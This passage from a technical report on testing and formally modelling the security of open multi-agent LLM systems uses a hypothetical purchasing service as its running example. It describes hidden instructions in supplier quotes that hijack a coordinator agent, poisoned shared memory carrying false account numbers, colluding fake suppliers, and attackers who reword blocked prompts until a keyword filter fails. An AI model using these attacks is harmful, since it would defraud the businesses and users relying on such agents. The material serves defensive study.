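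ACIArena scores ordinary performance separately, which helps to explain its attack results. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, attackers never hijacked a system called CAMEL but hijacked another, AutoGen, 47% of the time. Without any attack, CAMEL answered only 7% of the questions correctly and AutoGen answered 67%. An and colleagues conclude that CAMEL seems robust because it often fails to carry out instructions, including the attacker's.

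Neither benchmark would reveal the six overpriced chair quotes. ACIArena assumes a single malicious agent. A2ASecBench can place many false entries in a registry but doesn't test whether several admitted suppliers have the same owner.

### Attacks that the defence has not met before

A detector may do well in a benchmark because its developers used the same attacks to build it. To check for this, testers can develop the detector on all but one type of labelled attack, test it on the type left out, and repeat until each type has been left out once. They also have to set alarm thresholds without the missing type. Holding back a few examples of every type is a much easier test, because the detector has already learned from similar examples. G-Safeguard was much worse at spotting compromised agents when the type of attack was new to it. A detector such as AcMAS, which learns only from normal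 runs, has no attack types to leave out, so testers should hold back a type of ordinary task instead.

Testing several types of attack can also reveal that a defence reduces some and makes others worse. An and colleagues added sandwiching to MetaGPT, a system of agents that writes software. Hijacking fell from 79% to 10% and sabotage of the task from 80% to zero, but theft of information rose from 60% to 72%. They explain that attacks designed to steal information hide their request inside the legitimate task, so sandwiching reinforces the attack by repeating the task.

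Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Yin let an attacker rewrite each blocked attack after learning why the defence had stopped it. A keyword filter let through 20% of fixed attacks, but after seven rounds of rewriting it had failed in 83% of cases. The confirmation gate never failed, even though the attacker persuaded the model to propose the harmful action in 83% of cases. The gate checks a record that the attacker can't write to, so rewording the attack doesn't get past it.

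The filter may have declined partly because the attacker had more tries. If each new version of an attack had an independent 20% chance of getting through, about 79% of attacks would succeed within seven rounds. A fair test of adaptation should include a second attacker who gets the same number of fresh attempts but no feedback. The gate was tested on only 30 cases, so the experiment alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%. The way the gate works is a stronger reason to trust it, provided nobody can forge the record.

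The third thing to vary is what the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues studied groups of ten agents, two of them malicious, whose manager combined their responses. They varied whether the attackers saw the honest agents' responses, knew the rule for combining responses, and knew which model the manager used. In the news scenario, with a manager that summarised all the responses, attackers who knew none of this got their chosen false answer accepted on 49% of tasks. Seeing the honest responses raised this to 62%, and also knowing the rule raised it to 74%.

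Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but a system that relied on it would still have failed about half the time. Wang and colleagues' own rule worked whatever the attackers knew, which makes it a much better basis for an open system, where a supplier can learn how the coordinator chooses by bidding repeatedly. However, a single model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the tasks, helped the attackers and judged whether they had succeeded, so its mistakes could affect the results in several ways.

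### A test for changing membership

Yang and colleagues want testbeds to include agents managed by different parties and to follow them from discovery and admission through to removal. The purchasing company could start with four kinds of run that use the same orders. The percentages are invented and show how often the coordinator chooses the best genuine quote.

| | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
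| **Fixed membership** | 98% | 90% |
| **Changing membership** | 95% | 60% |

In the runs with changing membership, honest suppliers should join and leave at the same rate whether or not there is an attacker. Turnover alone then causes a loss of 3 points. The attacker causes a loss of 8 points when membership is fixed and 35 when it can change. A test with fixed membership would therefore have missed 27 of those 35 points, which depend on the attacker's use of joining and leaving.

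The attacker should have a set budget for registration fees and deposits, and the testers should try each of these changes separately before combining them:

1. **Joining:** the attacker adds agents one at a time. With ten honest voters, the test should include at least five malicious agents, enough to reach the one-third limit.
2. **Honest departures:** the attacker does nothing while honest agents leave.
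3. **Returning:** the registry suspends a malicious agent, which comes back under a new name. Testers record how long it takes to win as much business as before.
4. **Creating helpers:** an admitted agent creates others, and testers check whether they gain votes or permissions.
5. **Removal:** the company expels the attacker, and testers continue placing orders to see whether its records or delegated permissions still cause harm.

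For each change, testers should report the resources the attacker used and what the attacker gained. They should also report how many honest newcomers the defences turned away, because a registry that admits nobody would pass every attack test.

Results should also be compared with random guessing, whose failure rate depends on the number of options. In A2ASecBench, a discovery agent has to find one genuine supplier card among near-identical fakes. It failed 76% of the time with three fakes, 87% with five and 95% with seven. Random guessing would fail 75%, 83% and 88% of the time. Guessing would therefore produce most of the increase, and the result mainly shows that the agent could hardly tell the genuine card from the fakes, even with only three.

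## Can a threat model be proved complete?

Tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to try. A proof can rule out infinitely many attacks, but it needs an exact description of the system and of what the attacker can do, and it can't show that this description matches the real system.

A list of attacks can therefore be complete only relative to a formal model $M$ of the purchasing service, the set $C$ of things the attacker can do, and a protected property $\varphi$. The list is complete if it contains every sequence of steps in $M$ that uses only capabilities in $C$ and violates $\varphi$. A complete list can still omit an attack through a component that $M$ leaves out.

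### The strongest attacker within a model

Researchers have the most experience with such proofs for cryptographic protocols, which are exchanges of messages that let computers establish identities or share secrets. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described what became the standard attacker for this work. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* explains that every message between honest parties passes through this attacker, which can read, alter or redirect the message. But the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key, and can build new messages only from keys and messages it already has.

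*From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs* (Backes and Schunter, 2006) gives a simple version as three rules. Let $B$ be the set of messages the attacker has seen, and let $B \vdash M$ mean that the attacker can obtain $M$.

1. If $M$ is in $B$, then $B \vdash M$.
2. If $B \vdash M$ and $B \vdash K$, where $K$ is a key, then $B \vdash \text{encrypt}(M, K)$.
3. If $B \vdash \text{encrypt}(M, K)$ and $B \vdash K^{-1}$, the matching decryption key, then $B \vdash M$.

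An analyst proves that a supplier's price stays secret by showing that no chain of these rules, however long, lets the attacker obtain the price.

Lindell and Cervesato (2001), in *The Dolev-Yao Intruder is the Most Powerful Attacker*, showed that the Dolev-Yao attacker can imitate any attacker who treats messages as symbols and uses only data it is entitled to access. A proof of security against the Dolev-Yao attacker therefore covers all such attackers, however clever. Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato, in *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli*, showed that several compromised participants working together are equivalent to a single attacker against common cryptographic protocols. This doesn't carry over to the purchasing service, where six supplier agents can fake a competition that one could not fake alone.

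The Dolev-Yao attacker is the strongest only among attackers who follow the model's rules, which exclude guessing keys and statistical codebreaking. Backes and Schunter give an example from RSA, a widely used encryption method. If the public exponent is small, an attacker who knows $a$ and $b$ and sees the encryptions of $m$ and $am+b$ under the same key can calculate $m$ without the decryption key. A hidden instruction in a quote is also outside the model, because the rules describe who can read or build a message, not how a language model responds to it.

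### A proof about shopping agents that missed an attack

Backes and Schunter describe a protocol in which a customer's agent travels from shop to shop collecting offers. Each shop encrypts its offer for the customer, adds the next shop's name and a fingerprint of the previous entry, and signs the result. Changing an earlier offer should break the chain of fingerprints. A researcher used a theorem prover to prove that, under a Dolev-Yao attacker model, no shop could change earlier offers without the customer noticing.

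Another researcher then found an attack that works every time. Suppose the customer's agent has visited shops 1, 2 and 3 and then reaches shop 4, which is dishonest. Shop 4 sends its own agent back to shop 2, carrying only the entries made before shop 2's. Shop 2 signs a new offer on terms shop 4 chose, and shop 4 puts this offer into the customer's chain in place of the old one. Shop 3's entry no longer fits, so shop 4 drops it or replaces it in the same way. Every remaining signature and fingerprint is valid.

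The proof didn't cover this attack because the attacker in the model could manipulate messages but couldn't send its own agents, which anyone can do in an open system. Adding the missing capability would have exposed the attack, but Backes and Schunter point out that this comes close to the old habit of waiting for an attack and then fixing it. They propose a shared catalogue of attacker capabilities that grows over time, including the ability to choose the number of participants and their roles.

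They still consider these models very useful for finding flaws. An attack found in a Dolev-Yao model always works against the real protocol, but a proof that no attack exists in the model may not hold for the real protocol.

### Every path in a finite model

An attack graph, as Jha, Sheyner and Wing define it in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, represents all paths through a system that end with an intruder achieving a goal. Sheyner and colleagues showed how to produce one automatically in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Their method uses a model checker, a program that searches every state a formal model can reach:

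1. The analyst lists the facts that describe the system, the attacker's possible steps, and what each step requires and changes.
2. The model checker finds every state the attacker can reach from the start.
3. It keeps only the states from which the attacker can still violate the protected property, along with the steps that connect them.

The paper proves that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning that a run of the model violates the property if and only if it appears in the graph as an attack.

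Its example is a network with two computers behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. The intruder wants full control of the computer that runs a database without setting off an alarm. The alarm system monitors traffic from outside but not traffic between the two computers. The graph of undetected attacks shows where another monitor would help most.

The same method works on a small model of the purchasing service in which the attacker has four possible steps. The property is that the company makes only payments that an employee authorised.

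| Step | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Register a supplier agent | Nothing | The attacker can send quotes |
| Hide an instruction in a quote | A registered agent | The attacker controls the coordinator |
| Steal an employee's password | Nothing | The attacker can log in as the employee |
| Place a false order | Control of the coordinator, or the password | The company makes an unauthorised payment |

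If the attacker takes each step at most once and stops after the payment, there are seven possible attacks. The shortest is to steal a password and place an order. Another is to register, hide an instruction and place an order. The other five add unnecessary steps to one of these.

Suppose the company installs a perfect filter for quotes and requires employees to log in with a physical key that nobody can steal. The attacker can still register but can do nothing else, so the model checker produces a correct proof that the property holds.

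But the model has no shared memory, and the real service does. Adding the memory gives the attacker two more steps:

| Step | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a false account number for an established supplier | A registered agent | The memory contains the attacker's account number |
| Wait for a genuine order from that supplier | The false number in the memory | The company makes an unauthorised payment |

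The attacker can now register, write the false number and wait. This attack needs neither a password nor a hidden instruction, so the two new defences don't stop it. The model checker couldn't have found it earlier, because the model didn't include the memory.

Each yes-or-no fact added to a model doubles the number of conceivable states, so modelling everything quickly takes a lot of computation. The first version has four such facts and 16 conceivable states, and adding the memory makes 32. Thirty facts would give more than a billion. Model checkers can handle large models because they store sets of states compactly, but somebody still has to decide which facts to include.

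### Checking an attack tree against a system

Many companies draw attack trees by hand instead of generating graphs. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) shows how to compare such a tree with a formal model of the system. It describes each goal by the states in which an attack may start and the states in which it succeeds, and defines four ways a goal can correspond to the sub-goals beneath it.

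| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Meet | At least one path in the model achieves both the sub-goals and the main goal |
| Under-Match | Every path that achieves the sub-goals also achieves the main goal |
| Over-Match | Every path that achieves the main goal also achieves the sub-goals |
| Match | Both Under-Match and Over-Match hold |

Under-Match is enough for finding a vulnerability, because it means every attack in the tree is possible. Defenders need Over-Match, which means the tree includes every possible attack. Without it, they may block every branch and still leave a way in. In one of the paper's examples, a burglar wants to reach a safe without being seen, and the tree covers the doors and an ordinary window but not a window in the roof. Every attack in the tree would work, but one is missing, so the tree has Under-Match but not Over-Match.

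The check found the missing route only because the model of the building included the roof window. Similarly, a tree with two branches, one for stolen passwords and one for hidden instructions, passes all four checks against the first model of the purchasing service but fails Over-Match and Match against the model that includes the shared memory.

Audinot and colleagues proved that the checks are quick when sub-goals are alternatives or have a fixed order. When the attacker can pursue the sub-goals in any order, some checks may take impractically long. Audinot and colleagues expect few hand-drawn trees to have the Match property throughout, because experts rarely know everything about a system.

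A similar method can check defences. *Bridging Threat Models and Detections* (Prelipcean and Dima, 2025) translates an attack tree and a set of detection rules into the same formal language. Software then checks whether the rules cover every sequence of actions in the tree. If an attack has three steps that can occur in any order, there are six possible sequences, and a rule that expects only one of them misses the other five. Tests on two real malware families found mismatches between the trees and the rules.

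The purchasing company could use such a check to replace some judgements in its coverage matrix with proofs. However, the tree must be finite, and both the tree and the rules must describe actions the company can observe.

### How likely are the assumptions to hold?

A proof gives certainty if its assumptions are true, so a company also needs to know how likely they are to be true. David Powell named this probability assumption coverage in 1992. (It is separate from the coverage of attack types.) Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, expresses the idea as

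$$\Pr(\text{property}) = \Pr(\text{property} \mid X)\,\Pr(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ stands for the assumptions and $\varepsilon$ for cases in which they fail but the property survives anyway.

Suppose a defence protects the company in 99% of cases when its assumptions are true, and they are true 90% of the time. The company can count on protection in only $0.99 \times 0.90 = 89.1\%$ of cases. If the company also stayed protected whenever the assumptions were false, the total would be 99.1%, but an attacker will try to prevent that. Even a proof that the defence always works when its assumptions are true would raise the figure the company can count on only to 90%.

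If five independent assumptions are each 98% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about 90%, so a 90% estimate need not be pessimistic. The chance also falls over time. If a set of assumptions has a 99% chance of remaining true through each month, independently of other months, it has an 89% chance of remaining true for a year.

Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but they often require a larger system, which has more members that can fail. In Powell's comparison, a group that has to withstand two faulty members needs three members in total if the faulty ones can only crash, and seven if Byzantine faults are possible.

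Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of failing. The group of seven breaks down if three or more members fail, which happens in about 0.0034% of cases. The group of three breaks down if all its members fail, which happens in only 0.0001% of cases, but it also breaks down if any faulty member misbehaves instead of stopping. If one fault in a hundred is of this kind, the group of three breaks down in about 0.03% of cases and is the worse choice. If one fault in ten thousand is, it breaks down in about 0.0004% of cases and is the better choice.

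This reasoning works best for accidental failures, which have measurable rates. The assumption that no firm registers more than one supplier agent may have been true for years because nobody had a reason to break it. Once a dishonest firm learns that the company relies on this assumption, its past reliability is very little evidence that it will continue to hold.

### Looking for gaps with a grid

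A company without a formal model can look for gaps more systematically by checking combinations of categories. Yang and colleagues use four attacker positions, six interfaces and seven failures. If each attack crosses only one interface, there are $4 \times 6 \times 7 = 168$ combinations, or 24 for each failure.

Each of their eight recurring attack paths lists typical positions, interfaces and failures, so it can be placed on this grid. Together, the paths fill at most 58 of the 168 cells if every combination a path allows is included and overlaps are counted once.

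| Failure | Cells filled, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | 16 |
| Group decision | 12 |
| Containment | 10 |
| Confidentiality | 9 |
| Availability | 6 |
| Goal | 3 |
| Independence | 2 |

This leaves at least 110 empty cells, and a cell can be empty for three reasons:

- **The attack is impossible.** If a service never combines several agents' outputs into a decision, all 28 cells for collective commitment are impossible. They stop being impossible when somebody adds a vote.
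- **Nobody has studied it.** The cell for an infrastructure attacker who uses the monitoring system to breach confidentiality is empty. But anyone who controls the company's monitor could plainly read every supplier's quote.
- **Nobody has imagined it.** The company can't distinguish this case from the first by looking at the cell, because in both cases nobody can describe an attack.

The cell for a member who uses admission to undermine independence is also empty. It would cover how the registry let in six agents from one firm. The eight paths include members who undermine independence through messages and joint decisions, so they could still lead an analyst to the six chair quotes. But they wouldn't lead the analyst to the registry, which could have stopped the attack earliest.

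A filled cell isn't necessarily complete either, because it may list one known attack and omit a hundred unknown ones. Most serious attacks also cross several interfaces. The false approval of an assembly service crossed four between a supplier's report and a payment. If an attack can cross any number of the six interfaces, in any order and without repeats, there are 54,768 combinations. No company will examine them all, so the grid is more useful for finding questions than for proving that none remain.

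### Why agent systems are hard to model

Open agent systems are difficult to describe with a finite model, partly because agents communicate in ordinary language. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words. An analyst could reduce these to two categories, quotes with a hidden instruction and quotes without one, but the coordinator may obey one wording of an instruction and ignore another that means the same thing.

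Defining what an agent is allowed to do is also hard. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* represents an agent system as a set of agents, a shared knowledge base, tools and an environment, but acknowledges that nobody can list every authorised tool call for a task stated in ordinary language. If an employee asks for "something comfortable for reception", the authorised orders might include a sofa, four armchairs or a rug.

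New tools and members also change the model itself, so a proof for twenty agents may not hold for twenty-one.

Probability offers a partial answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a logic that can express statements such as "this property holds with probability at least 0.99", which suits language models better than a plain yes or no. However, the probabilities have to be estimated, and an estimate based on average quotes may not hold against a supplier who can try many wordings and send the coordinator the one most likely to succeed.

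The analyst can instead assume the worst, as Dantuluri and Sundi do, and let the coordinator in the formal model do anything its permissions allow. The analyst then doesn't have to predict how the coordinator will react to language. The company could still prove that no order exceeds the bank's limit, but not that the coordinator chooses a good supplier.

### Recent formal models and what they leave out

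*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found no formal security model for agents comparable to the Dolev-Yao model. According to the survey, such a model would need a precise language for describing agents' behaviour and security properties, a description of the attacker's capabilities, and theorems for combining proofs about a system's parts into a proof about the whole system.

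*AgentRFC* (2026) gives a Dolev-Yao attacker three more abilities: hiding instructions in a tool's output, exaggerating what an agent is authorised to do, and passing on more authority than the agent received. Its formal models represent each ability as an explicit action, separate from the protocol's normal actions. The three abilities would cover several threats to the purchasing service, but not one owner posing as several competitors.

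Acharya and Gupta model agents that use the Model Context Protocol. Their model has finite sets of agents, servers and tools, and they define four properties. One of these, tool integrity, means that whenever an agent uses a tool, the tool's definition is the same as the one the user approved. Software can check this by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing it with the current definition's fingerprint before each use.

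This check runs during operation and doesn't prove in advance that no definition will change. It also can't detect a rug pull that leaves the approved definition unchanged. The paper excludes attacks on a language model's reasoning from its model and describes proofs about combinations of secure tools as an open problem.

Other work starts from the protocol between agents. *A2ABreak* (2026) analyses A2A as a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It notes that an earlier comparison of agent protocols relied on a literature review instead of analysing the specification. However, agents can still negotiate a bad deal over a sound protocol. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that security work on A2A had concentrated on authentication and impersonation, and that no known security work checked the strategy of the negotiations.

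An analyst can also check one plan at a time instead of modelling the whole system. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), a language model turns a user's request into a plan, and software checks the plan before it runs. The test scenario was a simplified security centre where an agent investigates alerts under seven rules. One rule forbids the agent from disconnecting a computer before a human approves, and another forbids it from taking strong action before opening a ticket.

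A plan is much easier to check than everything an agent might say. The purchasing company could use this method to prove that every plan asks the employee to confirm before any payment. The proof would hold even for the chair order, where the employee could confirm the €4,900 quote without knowing that all six bids came from the same firm.

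## How can the threats missing from a model be estimated?

The purchasing company can estimate how many threats a formal model leaves out by looking at how much analysts usually miss, and by using statistics that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Nobody can count the missing threats directly or work out their number from a proof based on the model.

### How much do trained analysts miss?

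The precision of a threat list is the share of listed threats that are real, and its recall is the share of real threats that are on the list. If the purchasing service faces 40 threats and an analyst lists 20, of which 16 are real, precision is 80% and recall is 40%.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), measured how many threats analysts missed when using STRIDE, a method that takes analysts through six kinds of threat. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science used it in teams. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, using a published catalogue of STRIDE threats. About 60 threats in the catalogue applied to the system, and the average team found 21. The best team missed 2 and the worst missed 52.

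The students didn't realise how much they had missed. They rated the task as easy or of normal difficulty, although teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. Teams that worked longer didn't find more threats. The company therefore shouldn't take an analyst's confidence, or a long series of meetings, as evidence that its list is nearly complete.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested two versions of STRIDE with 110 students, who analysed a home monitoring system. One version examines each component separately, and the other examines pairs of interacting components.

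| Study | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, with some security controls in the system | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, one component at a time | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs of components | 13 | 60% | 49% |

The pairwise version found less, which may surprise someone worried about interaction. The students may have struggled with its more complicated instructions. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students and found no significant difference in precision or in correct threats per hour. They didn't measure recall again, so the difference in recall rests on one experiment. Neither version would be likely to reveal the six chair quotes.

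All these participants were students, and experienced engineers who know their own system may do better.

### Language models as analysts

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared two tools on two applications that are insecure on purpose, so that people can practise finding the flaws. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses the language model GPT-5, while Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies STRIDE without a language model. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications, which have 70 known flaws. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether each tool had listed at least one threat that described it.

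ThreMoLIA's lists covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), and those from Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Microsoft's tool found every flaw in some conventional categories, such as the handling of login sessions, but missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's figure combines two configurations for the larger application. Each of its three configurations alone covered 46 to 54 of that application's 63 flaws.

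The score doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could score highly by listing thousands. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat without a matching flaw may still be valid, and they leave measuring precision to later work.

Other experiments test language models on the narrower skill of assigning a given threat to its STRIDE category. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G phone networks. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. Neither result measures how many threats a model would miss, because a model that classifies threats correctly may still fail to identify them without being given them.

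The length of a generated list doesn't show how many threats are missing either. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to draw attack trees, and reports 240 attack steps using 89 distinct techniques. Without an independent estimate of the total number of steps, readers can't tell whether 240 is nearly all of them or a tenth.

### When the reference list is incomplete

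Measuring a threat model's recall, the share of real threats it includes, requires a complete list of those threats, which nobody has. Researchers use a reference list instead, which may also have gaps.

Scandariato and colleagues used the STRIDE catalogue as their reference. They accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched a catalogue entry, so reporting a real threat outside the catalogue would have lowered a team's precision, while missing it would not have affected recall. The 36% recall is therefore the share of the catalogue's threats that students found with the catalogue in front of them, and their recall of all real threats could have been lower.

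Tuma and Scandariato prepared a separate reference for each team, based on the diagram the team had drawn, so a team that forgot to draw a component probably wasn't marked down for missing the threats to it. With the same scoring, an analyst who left the shared memory out of a diagram of the purchasing service could score 100% without mentioning false delivery records.

Suppose the service faces 60 threats, but the reference list contains only 40 of them. An analyst finds 30 real threats, 24 of which are on the list. Measured against the list, the analyst's recall is 24/40, or 60%, but the true figure is 30/60, or 50%. The measured precision is 24/30, or 80%, even though every threat the analyst listed is real.

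A reference list written by experts can easily have gaps. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) used a language model to extract attacks and defences from research papers on mobile phone networks, then compared the results with a list compiled by people. The model produced 125 items that were not on the human list. A mechanical comparison would count all 125 as errors, including any valid ones that the human readers had overlooked.

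Testing analysts on known flaws depends less on experts' judgement, because the flaws definitely exist. The purchasing company could build a test copy of its service with hidden weaknesses, including a registry that never checks whether suppliers share an owner. It could then give analysts only the diagram and see whether they list that threat. This would measure the analysts' recall only for weaknesses that the builders thought of.

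### What agreement between lists can show

A second list can reveal gaps in the first. It is harder to draw conclusions when two lists agree.

Shen and colleagues checked each candidate threat to the Model Context Protocol against older threat lists. They called a candidate "covered" if an older list fully described how the attack works, "partial" if an older category was too general, and "novel" if nothing described it adequately. They cross-referenced covered candidates to the older list and gave partial and novel ones their own entries. They then merged candidates that had the same cause and point of attack, and split those that needed different remedies.

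The share of novel candidates would roughly indicate how much the older lists had missed, but the paper doesn't report how many candidates fell into each group. It names three threats that supposedly have no counterpart in the OWASP lists, including the rug pull, where a tool changes its behaviour after gaining trust. But its comparison table puts all three under OWASP categories, with the rug pull under supply-chain vulnerabilities. Whether a threat counts as new therefore depends on how broadly the reader interprets the old category.

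Shen and colleagues also report that their list covers all ten categories in each of two OWASP lists. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because they used both OWASP lists as sources. Similarly, suppose one survey lists 20 attacks and four later surveys copy those 20 and add one each. All five will include the same 20 attacks, but the later four provide hardly any independent confirmation.

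Tests and lists of threats can also come from the same sources. Baek and colleagues warn against treating the experimental studies and the 11 benchmarks in their review as independent samples, because ten of the benchmarks are associated with those studies.

Lists can also agree because their compilers rejected the same threats. Shen and colleagues removed every candidate that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory or a real system. This makes the remaining 38 entries more credible, but it excludes attacks that are possible but untried. If every compiler applied this rule, all the lists would omit those attacks.

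Agreement between threat lists is more informative when their compilers have different knowledge. The purchasing company could ask a procurement fraud investigator to list threats before seeing anyone else's list. The investigator might miss a hidden instruction in a quote but would probably think quickly of six bids from one owner.

### When new sources stop adding threats

Researchers who build a list of threats from documents or interviews often stop at saturation, the point where new sources no longer add new types of threat. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop collecting sources of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

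A table of five security tools in Shen and colleagues' paper provides an example. Suppose an analyst knew nothing about threats to the protocol and collected attack types by reading what each tool covers. In the order of the table, the first tool would provide four types, the second would add three, and the other three would add one each. The analyst would have ten types and might expect to find only a few more. The full list has 38. (The paper's text says that the tools together cover "at most 18", but its table names only ten.)

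Later tools add little partly because they do similar jobs, such as scanning tool descriptions or filtering requests. None covers approval fatigue, in which an attacker hides a dangerous request among so many routine ones that a tired employee approves it.

A search can also speed up again after it seems to have slowed down. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) studied fuzzers, programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs. After ten minutes, one fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of a program's statements. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that found something new, so one discovery can lead to many others. The same can happen to human analysts. Once someone realises that suppliers can act together, they quickly think of price-fixing, joint complaints and fake competition.

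The company should therefore trust saturation more if its last few sources were of different kinds, such as a fraud investigator, an auction economist and reports of real incidents.

### Estimating the total from two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed.

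Two teams of threat analysts can replace the two catches. Suppose one team finds 30 threats to the purchasing service, another finds 24, and 18 threats are on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30 threats, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all threats, its 24 threats are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. In general, when two teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats with $m$ in common, the estimate is

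$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

The teams have found $30 + 24 - 18 = 36$ different threats, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of 16 would give an estimated total of 45, with 7 unseen, while an overlap of 20 would give a total of 36, with 2 unseen.

The experiment by Adamov and colleagues allows a rough check, because the number of known flaws is available. On the larger application, two of ThreMoLIA's configurations covered 54 and 52 flaws, and their merged results covered 58. If the merged results include every flaw that either configuration covered, the two had 48 flaws in common. Capture-recapture then estimates a total of $54 \times 52 / 48 = 58.5$ flaws, which suggests that the merged results missed almost none. But the application had 63 known flaws, so they missed five. Both configurations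 used the same language model and much of the same information, so they probably missed some flaws for the same reasons.

### When the two-team estimate goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that all threats are equally easy to find, that different teams' names for the same threat can be matched, and that the set of threats doesn't change. All four assumptions are doubtful for an open multi-agent system.

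Teams that use the same sources will find more of the same threats than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the service faces 40 threats that appear in a well-known catalogue and 20 that appear in no source. Both teams use only the catalogue. One finds 75% of its threats and the other 60%, so on average they find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. These are the figures from the first example, so the estimate is again 40, although the true total is 60. The estimate would still be 40 if there were 200 threats outside the catalogue.

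Teams that deliberately divide the work have the opposite problem. If one team focuses on the registry and the other on the shared memory, they might have only 6 threats in common, and the estimate would rise to 120.

Differences in how hard threats are to find usually make the estimate too low as well. Suppose that each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 30 obvious threats and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones. On average, each team finds 27 threats, and the two teams have 19.5 in common. The estimate is about 37 instead of 60, because nearly all the overlap comes from obvious threats. Attacks that involve several agents are likely to be among the subtle ones. The estimate can be too high instead if the teams have complementary skills, so that threats obvious to one are subtle to the other.

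Inconsistent names can make the estimate too high or too low. One team may write "memory poisoning" where the other writes "false delivery record". If reviewers miss 6 of the 18 shared threats because the names differ, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimate rises from 40 to 60. If they treat every hidden instruction as the same threat, they will find matches that don't exist, and the estimate will be too low. The list by Nguyen and colleagues would cause both kinds of error because it repeats some threats and groups several others under one heading. A third person should standardise the names before anyone counts the overlap.

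The set of threats also changes as agents and tools come and go. Suppose a system has 40 threats in both March and June, but a fifth of the March threats have been replaced by June. The first team finds 30 threats in March, and about 24 of those still exist in June. A second team then finds 60% of the current threats, so its list has 24 entries, about 14.4 of which are expected to be on the first team's list. The estimate is $30 \times 24 / 14.4 = 50$, which is too high for either month. Having both teams work in the same week on the same version of the system avoids this problem, but the estimate then applies only to that version and excludes threats introduced later, such as by a new supplier in July.

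These errors won't reliably cancel out. If the teams have agreed on names for the threats and studied the same version of the whole system, the remaining errors mostly make the estimate too low, so the company should read an estimate of 4 unseen threats as "probably at least 4".

### Estimating the chance of meeting a new type

Capture-recapture uses two lists. A second method, the Good-Turing estimate, uses a single series of observations. Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good later published it. If $n$ test attacks include $f_1$ types that appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new type is

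$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the company collects 200 test attacks and sorts them into types, and 6 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attack is of a new type is $6/200 = 3\%$. This is because an attack picked at random from the 200 has a 6 in 200 chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the other 199. At this rate, the company would need about 33 more attacks on average to find a new type.

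The 3% is a share of attacks, not of attack types. Many types could be missing if each is rare. A related formula, called Chao1, gives a lower limit for the number of types. If the company has seen $S$ types, of which $f_1$ appeared once and $f_2$ appeared twice, there are probably at least about

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

types in total. If the 200 attacks included 20 types, with 6 seen once and 3 seen twice, the formula would give $20 + 36/6 = 26$. At least six types would probably be missing.

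The five security tools are a harsher test of this formula. Of the ten types they cover, five appear under only one tool each and three under two, so the formula suggests about 14 types in total. Shen and colleagues list 38. The formula gives only a lower limit, but a reader who took it as a best guess would expect 4 missing types when at least 28 were missing.

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species. In one week, a fuzzer ran 973 million inputs through an image-processing program. It found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408 and caused no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also explains why the Good-Turing estimate is useful even when tests expose no errors. Any input that causes an error must then belong to a species the fuzzer hasn't seen, so the next input is at most as likely to cause an error as it is to reveal a new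 species.

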